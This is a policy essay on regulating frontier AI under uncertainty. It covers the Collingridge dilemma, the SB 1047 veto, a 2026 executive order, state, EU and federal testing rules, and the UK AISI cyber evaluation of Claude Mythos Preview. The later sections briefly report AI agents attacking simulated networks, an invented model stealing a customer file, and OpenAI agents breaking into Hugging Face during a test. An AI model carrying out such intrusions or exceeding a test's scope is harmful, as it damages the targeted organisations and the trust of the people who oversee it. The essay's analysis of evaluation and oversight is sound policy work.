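Some people who oppose AI laws have no money at stake. A governor may believe that the risks are serious and still refuse to sign a bill, because nobody seems to know yet what a good rule would require. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

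General-purpose AI shows both sides of the dilemma. The European Commission drafted the AI Act before ChatGPT was released and included no separate rules for general-purpose models. By 2026, universities, health systems and banks had built on those models. That summer, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its frontier models for nineteen days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that customers learned without warning that officials could switch off a supplier they relied on.

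Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that a mistake they discover late does less damage. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, also says in describing the "evidence dilemma" that a bad rule can become hard to change. So far, AI laws have not been very hard to change, as the EU and Colorado showed. A federal law that overrides state rules would probably last longer, since only Congress could repeal it. The fear of locking in a bad rule is therefore a stronger argument against a weak national standard that displaces state laws than against one state's disclosure law.

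Caution can be a reason to regulate or a reason not to. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a version of the precautionary principle, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because regulation creates risks too. A strict AI rule might delay a useful medicine or help a less careful rival catch up. A cautious legislator therefore has to weigh the risk of imposing an unnecessary rule against the risk of lacking a necessary one.

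### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance society needs a certain AI rule. If the government imposes the rule and society doesn't need it, the loss from wasted effort and reduced innovation is 1 unit. If society needs the rule and doesn't have it, the harm is 20 units. If society needs the rule and has it, the rule prevents that harm and causes no net loss.

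Acting now costs 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in expectation. Waiting, with no chance to act later, costs 0.1 × 20 = 2.

Waiting becomes more attractive if the government may get a second chance. Let *w* be the probability that, if the rule is needed, a warning comes in time and the government then acts with no extra loss. The expected loss from waiting is then 2 × (1 − *w*), which is less than the 0.9 from acting now only if *w* is above 0.55. A government that waits is therefore betting that it will probably see the danger and respond before the harm occurs.

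The answer changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting wins if *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 2 − 2*w* | Above 55% |
| The rule has a 2% chance of being needed | 0.98 | 0.4 − 0.4*w* | Anything |
| An unneeded rule costs 3 | 2.7 | 2 − 2*w* | Anything |
| The rule prevents only half the harm, now or later | 1.9 | 2 − *w* | Above 10% |
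| Acting after a warning costs 5 | 0.9 | 2 − 1.5*w* | Above 73% |

People who favour early rules usually argue that the harm could be enormous and that a warning may come too late. People who favour waiting argue that rules would slow innovation or shrink the lead over China more than supporters admit, and that nobody has shown the rules would work. The two sides also disagree about how likely it is that a rule is needed. Someone can accept that a catastrophe would be very harmful and still reasonably oppose a bill that would prevent only half the harm, if they think the catastrophe is unlikely or the bill's drawbacks are too large.

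The difficulty of passing laws also affects this calculation. For *w* to be high, the danger must become visible in time and lawmakers must then act on it. A Congress that needs several years to pass a bill therefore has a weaker case for waiting than a parliament that can legislate in a month. But a slow Congress would also be slow to repeal an unnecessary rule, which makes acting too early more harmful.

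### Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to that particular rule but agreed with much of the case for it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He also disagreed with people who said there was no problem or that California had no role in solving it.

Newsom's first objection was that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. Size and cost are imperfect signs of danger, but a law that misses some dangerous models can still reduce the risk from the ones it covers. Extending it to small models would also burden more companies, which could add to his other worry, that the bill would curtail innovation.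 A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold, so the threshold was probably not his decisive objection.

Newsom also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is a good argument about discrimination in hiring, where the harm depends on how the employer uses the software, but a weaker one about the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window, which few people would call a high-risk setting. SB 53 also defines the models it covers without regard to their use.

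Newsom argued that the technology was still in its infancy and that rules had to keep pace with it. SB 1047 partly addressed this by letting a state agency change the computation threshold, with approval from a new board. Newsom mentioned the board at the start of his veto message but did not explain why this arrangement would be too slow. The bill's other requirements, such as the yearly audit, were written into the statute and would have been harder to update.

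Finally, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute and to risk analyses he had ordered from state agencies. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous month on "specific, known risks" from AI. He did not say what evidence would be enough for a law on catastrophic risk. The audits and incident reports required by SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence. California also did not control the federal institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models.

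Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the strictness of the bill, which also included the release ban. Newsom's later approval of SB 53, which has no such ban, suggests that he objected more to the strictness of SB 1047 than to regulating large models.

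The veto delayed California's first frontier law by a year, and no disaster of the kind SB 1047 described happened in that time. This does not show that waiting was right. In the invented example, the rule is needed only one time in ten, so nine out of ten governments that wait will suffer no harm, even if waiting was a bad bet.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump faced a similar decision in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before the model became widely available. The administration then began to consider government reviews of new models. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* cited a New York Times report that White House staff had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans. A White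 House official called talk of an order "speculation".

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that a model might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a company sell a medicine. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down his remarks inside the administration (Tech Policy Press).

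It is unclear how close the administration came to a mandatory system. Citing unnamed sources, Mitchell (2026) reported on 20 May in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that officials had earlier considered a draft requiring companies to give the government early access to new models. She also reported that some officials had wanted to make pre-release review a condition of winning government contracts. The later draft was voluntary. It leaked in full and appears in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

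| Version | Government access to a model | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft, as reported | Before release | Yes |
| Leaked draft, May | Up to 90 days before other trusted partners get it | No, and no licensing |
| Signed order, 2 June | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | No, and no licensing |

Trump was due to sign the May draft on the 21st. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had called him that morning. Lennett (2026) adds in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg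 also lobbied against the draft. Gizmodo cites another explanation, reported by Politico, that some of the chief executives could not come.

Trump's reason is hard to reconcile with a voluntary order, because a company that thought a 90-day review would make it lose its lead could have declined to take part. The objection makes more sense if companies would face pressure to participate, or if a later government would make the reviews compulsory. Sacks also made this argument, and he remained worried even after officials added the clause against licensing.

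Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, also acknowledged that a developer that took part would release its model later than one that did not, and they doubted that CAISI had enough staff for the work. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who had pointed to six model releases in three months. If all six had used the full 90 days, officials would have had about six models under review at any time. A 30-day limit would cut that to about two, but it would also give testers a third of the time with each model.

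*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials pushed for 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won on timing but lost overall, because the signed order was practically the same document.

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access,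 and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. This process does not cover chemical or biological weapons, and the order does not specify what officials should do if they find a model dangerous.

Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Lennett reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that it could give officials more ways to control AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the lack of licensing but cautioned that classified tests could still turn officials into gatekeepers and favour established companies.

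Within weeks the government had restricted access to frontier models anyway. In June it used export controls, a separate legal power, to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of companies for two weeks, apparently at the government's request. The order's clause against licensing did not prevent either step, because it says only that section 3 does not authorise a licensing system and leaves officials' other powers unchanged. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion.

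These events partly support both sides of the May argument. Sacks had feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and in practice companies soon had little choice. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without a settled process, the government would improvise under pressure and overreach. Something close to that happened while agencies were still writing the framework. A clearer statute might have addressed both concerns by stating when officials may restrict a model, for how long, and how the developer can appeal.

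The administration finished the framework by the start of August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret on 13 October. Just Security had argued that the order built much of what a mandatory system would need, above all a government test that could show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. But legislators who cannot see the results will find it hard to use them when deciding whether a mandatory system is necessary.

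### How much evidence should a law need?

Newsom's appeal to evidence was part of a wider call for "evidence-based AI policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agreed that evidence is essential, but argued that demanding too much of it before any regulation would lead governments to neglect some risks. They compared the AI debate with those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

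They also argued that the available evidence is a biased sample. AI companies choose which results to disclose, and researchers can more readily study harms that are easy to measure or have already happened than harms that are diffuse or unprecedented. A government that demands direct proof that AI can cause a new kind of catastrophe may get that proof only when the catastrophe happens.

The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies were disputing existing results. Much of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk does not exist yet, so a person who asks for more of it may be sincere. The comparison is fairer when a developer keeps worrying test results private and tells legislators that the risks are unproven.

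*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors, defended evidence-based policy and argued that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it. It said governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Casper and his co-authors wanted governments to start with similar measures. Their 15 regulatory goals include independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

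The two papers therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, but rules that restrict a release are harder to agree on. A legislator could accept every proposal from Bommasani and his co-authors and still wait for better evidence before banning a release. The history that Casper and his co-authors describe suggests that this wait may never end, because opponents can always ask for one more study. Legislators who want to wait could guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would change their minds.

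### Can a law produce its own evidence?

If lawmakers lack evidence, they can start with a law that requires companies to supply it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, called this approach "trust but verify". SB 53 applies it by letting companies design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose what they do.

The fullest defence so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report the Carnegie Endowment published in November. It argues that SB 53 can ease the evidence dilemma because the law's disclosures will inform later and possibly stricter laws. It also says it makes sense for companies to design the safeguards, because they hold much of the technical knowledge, while public bodies check their claims. The writing group knows the subject well but is not detached from it. One member, Mariano-Florentino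 Cuéllar, helped lead the original California report and has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the state office that receives developers' incident reports.

The invented example shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose that without disclosure, lawmakers have a 40 percent chance of getting a timely warning when a rule is needed, and that they always act on warnings. The expected loss from waiting is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so acting now is better, with a loss of 0.9. Now suppose that a disclosure law adds a loss of 0.1 but raises the chance of a warning to 80 percent. The expected loss from waiting with disclosure is 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is lower than the loss from either acting now or waiting without disclosure.

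But if lawmakers act in time on only half the warnings, the chance of a useful response falls back to 40 percent. The expected loss from waiting with disclosure is then 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.3, and the government should have passed the stricter rule at the start. A disclosure law can justify waiting only if someone is able and willing to act on what it reveals.

SB 53 may also produce fewer warnings than its supporters hope. Its incident reports mostly come after the harm, and without independent audits the state depends heavily on what companies choose to include in their own assessments. Casper and his co-authors were worried about this bias. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses. They write that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They think regulation of frontier AI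 should go further than SB 53.

The response to Mythos gives a rough idea of how quickly American governments act on a warning. The president signed his order within two months of Anthropic's announcement, and Illinois enacted its audit law within three. After eight months, Congress had passed no frontier law. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to require government reviews before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but it had only been referred to two committees.

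Legislators could shorten this delay by deciding on the response in advance. Holden Karnofsky proposed commitments of the form "if a model can do X, its developer must do Y" in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also for Carnegie. A statute could use the same form, for example by requiring stronger safeguards once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. Companies would not pay for those safeguards until a model reached that point, and Congress would not need to pass another law when one did. The statute would need a test good enough to establish when the duty begins. In the example, a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so legislators should tolerate a fair number of false alarms to avoid one miss.

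## What do present rules and bills require by way of testing?

A law that takes effect when a model reaches some capability depends on someone testing for that capability. The government's role in testing can vary. The weakest kind of law only requires a developer to publish a safety plan. A stronger one requires the developer to test the model and report the results, or to submit to an independent audit. A still stronger law gives the government access to the model so it can run its own tests, and the strongest requires an official to approve the release.

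California and New York require plans and published results, and Illinois adds an audit. The European Union can demand access to models. None of them requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. China comes closer, because companies there must pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot before launch, but the assessment deals largely with prohibited content.

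### Plans and published results

The central section of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" a list of subjects, but it doesn't specify any test or score. A company that commits in its framework to a mock cyberattack before every release breaks the law if it skips one, while a company that commits only to having senior staff consider cyber risk may comply just by doing that. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the level of detail in these frameworks is one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

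Similarly, the penalty clause allows fines when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). It does not list a dangerous test result as grounds for a fine. An analysis for the California State Assembly fairly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

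New York's RAISE Act now works in much the same way. DLA Piper (2026) found that the three state laws are very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could use its rule-making power to ask developers for particular kinds of results, but it cannot block a release.

### What the auditors check

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to have a framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety.

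The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure, and explains any material departures. That section bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor could check whether a published score matches the logs. But the act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the thresholds are sensible or the model is safe, so a developer that faithfully follows a lax plan can get a clean report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift towards independent verification, which is accurate as long as "verification" means checking that a company did what it promised.

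A model released just after one audit could also be in use for most of a year before the next. Even then, the act entitles the state's emergency agency and attorney general only to a redacted copy of the report. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the details of a successful simulated attack could qualify on several of those grounds.

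California has taken a different route to outside checks with SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The law sets up a scheme for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems under state requirements on expertise, methods and independence. The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

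Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessments, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which will convene working groups to help identify standards. California will therefore have a list of auditors before it requires an audit. This order makes some sense, because a duty to hire a qualified auditor is of little use until someone has defined what makes an auditor qualified.

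In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later.

### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act directly requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. Providers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

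The "state of the art" changes over time, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice explains how a company can meet that standard. The code is voluntary. Most leading developers signed it in 2025, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means.

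A signatory must assess at least four risks for each covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must elicit the model's abilities thoroughly enough that the test reflects what a realistic attacker could get from it. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. It then compares the results with acceptance criteria written in advance. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must fix the problem, limit the release or hold the model back.

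The company writes those criteria itself, as in California, but in the EU it has to justify them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Signatories send the office a report on each model, normally by the time they put it on the market.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts, and it can require the access it needs to do so, including to the source code. It can then tell the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. The largest fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, developers give the government access voluntarily, under the June 2026 executive order and agreements with CAISI.

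### Two bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, would separate the question of whether a developer follows its plan from the question of whether the plan is good. The state laws treat these as one question.

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for any "large" developer, meaning one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's six sponsors, argued in the Office of Congressman Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying coverage to spending spares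 start-ups. The spending test also covers companies that invest heavily before they earn much, which the states' revenue tests would miss. Because the bill sets revenue minimums too, a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would need neither an audit nor a verification organization, although it would have to publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents.

The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's plan and protections achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that phrase as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike the state laws, the bill sets a safety standard, but that standard could permit a great deal of risk. On a simple reading, a model that would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster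 would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The definition also doesn't specify how to compare money with lives.

If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends a correction. The developer has fourteen days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The bill does not list ignoring the advice as a violation in itself, though the Commerce Department could write rules requiring some corrections. The department would also set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and the US attorney general could ask a court to order compliance.

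Under a separate emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It lasts up to 45 days.
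3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a Secretary might need to show only that a serious risk exists now, not that a disaster is about to happen. The order would normally also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not escape it by training a copy.

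Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require government testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and make participation mandatory above a computation threshold. The threshold in the bill is 10^26 operations. Officials could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, and nobody could deploy a covered model without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

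The bill sets no standard that a model must meet in testing, though it is often taken for a licensing scheme. A developer that took part and handed over what officials asked for would have complied, whatever the tests found. The department would report to Congress and propose a permanent system, which might include licensing. The government would learn before release what a model can do, but it would need some other power to act on the results.

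### The instruments compared

The first table shows whom each rule or bill covers and how it deals with testing. The revenue and spending figures for the FRONTIER Act are three-year totals.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What must be tested | Who chooses the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Catastrophic risk, as the company's framework provides | Developer |
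| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Developer; the auditor decides how to audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers and auditors | Nothing compulsory for developers | Verifier, within state requirements |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | Developer, to a state-of-the-art standard; the Commission for its own tests |
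| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations; audits above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending; verifiers above $5 billion and $10 billion | Catastrophic risk, compliance with the plan and, for the largest, the plan's adequacy | Developer; the verifier uses methods approved by the Commerce Department |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Whatever the federal programme covers | Energy Department |
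| White House accord | Six companies | No named test; an outside auditor | Company and auditor |

The second table gives the consequences.

| Instrument | Who sees the results | What a bad result triggers | Penalty for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public, in summary; a state office, for internal use | Whatever the framework promises | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | The public, in summary; state officials | Whatever the framework promises | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
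| Illinois SB 315 | As in California; the public and the state also get a redacted audit report | Whatever the framework promises | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company that commissions the assessment | Nothing automatic | None for developers that decline an assessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office | A duty to reduce the risk; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
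| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The public, in part; the Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an order |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Energy Department | No automatic ban | At least $1 million a day |
| White House accord | Company and auditor | Nothing with legal force | None |

### One model in three places

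The invented company whose model stole the customer file in seven of twenty runs has a framework that forbids release without stronger protections if the model succeeds in a quarter of runs. Suppose the company has $20 billion in yearly revenue and trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, so all the laws apply. Its new protections turned out to be weak, but its managers want to launch anyway.

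In California, the company could break its framework and risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, an amount it earns every 26 minutes. It could also raise the threshold from 25 to 50 percent on the morning of the launch. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, so the public might learn of the new threshold weeks after the model's release. The company would have to publish the score, at least in summary, when it released the model. But it would not have to warn the state sooner, because a test score does not count as an incident.

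SB 53 gives no official the power to stop this launch. If the company had broken its framework, the attorney general might seek a court order under California's general law against unlawful business practices, but that use of the law is untested. If the company had changed its framework first, there would be no violation to sue over.

The position in Illinois in 2028 would be almost the same. A large developer may not deploy a model there without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement contains the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The yearly auditor would probably find and report a broken threshold. If the managers had changed the threshold properly, the auditor would report only the change.

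In the EU, the company would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross 10^25 operations. If the company had signed the code, it could not release a model that failed its own criteria, and it would have to defend to the AI Office a sudden change from 25 to 50 percent. The Commission could run its own simulated attack and restrict or withdraw the model if the concern proved serious. A fine could reach about $600 million. But there is no approval step, and the company's report may arrive on the day of release, so the Commission would probably be acting on a model that Europeans were already using.

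The Commission is the only authority administering these laws that could take the model off the market, and it could do so only in Europe. The US government might find another way, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who thought the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would then have to connect seven successes in a mock office with the deaths or serious injuries of more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, and would need evidence beyond the test score to do so.

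### Should developers set their own standard?

All three state laws require a developer to follow its own plan but don't set a level of safety the plan must reach. The main argument for this approach, made by AEI's Bailey, is that a company can replace an outdated test in a week, while a legislature would need to pass another bill. Bailey adds that the laws hold developers to their safety commitments. This is an improvement, because before SB 53 a company could quietly abandon a published policy without breaking any law on AI safety.

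Developers also know more about their models than officials do, and governments can use what developers publish to compare their practices. If one developer tests for a danger that its competitors have ignored, the competitors will have to explain why they didn't test for it, at least to the public.

The developer that makes the clearest promises then faces the strictest legal requirements. Suppose one company commits to hold back any model that succeeds in at least 25 percent of simulated attacks, while a rival commits to "weigh all relevant evidence". If both release models that score 35 percent, the first company has broken the law and the rival probably hasn't, although the models are equally dangerous. A sensible company lawyer would therefore advise vaguer wording. A company under pressure from competitors also has a reason to loosen its plan just when its models become more capable,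 and the state laws allow this as long as the company explains the change.

The speed of AI development is a much better reason for flexible tests than for flexible standards, because tests go out of date quickly, while a society's view of how much risk of mass death is acceptable does not change with each new model. A legislature could therefore set the level of safety itself and let an agency or licensed verifiers update the tests, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act divides the work.

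Setting that level is hard. A number, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe, would be clear, but nobody knows how to derive a probability that small from a score in a mock office. A phrase, such as SB 1047's ban on releases that posed an "unreasonable risk", avoids false precision but leaves others to decide what it means. If Newsom had signed the bill, a judge would eventually have had to decide whether seven runs out of twenty was unreasonable.

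## What can a test before release show?

Before a judge or regulator can act on a score such as seven in twenty, somebody has to work out what it implies about attacks on real companies. That takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can make the conclusion wrong even if the testers counted correctly.

In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had just drawn attention in Washington.

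### From a feared harm to a score

Testers begin with a harm they want to prevent, such as a criminal using a model to take over a company's network. They can't let the model attack a real company, so they need a proxy, a safe task that requires similar skills. AISI's main proxy is a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

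The choice of proxy matters. AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each puzzle tests one skill, while a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across several machines. A model could do well on the puzzles and still fail to complete an attack on a network.

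The next step is elicitation. AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Performance kept improving with more tokens up to that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score.

Scoring was fairly simple because software can check whether an attacker has reached a given point in the network. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Scoring is much harder when someone has to judge whether a model's advice about a virus would help a terrorist.

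The threshold, like the invented company's 25 percent, has to come from outside the test.

The last step is to infer what the model could do in the real world. AISI concluded that it could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

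Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a sceptical argument about this step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This is good evidence that high scores don't lead directly to catastrophe, but weaker evidence about what the models can do, because the outcome also depends on their safeguards, on companies' defences and on whether anyone with access wants to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test.

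### How much do ten attempts show?

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be well below or above 30 percent. A 95 percent interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result, and with only ten attempts that range is wide.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (a later version of it) | 60% | 26% to 88% |
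| 7 of 20 (the invented company's model) | 35% | 15% to 59% |
| 30 of 100 (invented) | 30% | 21% to 40% |

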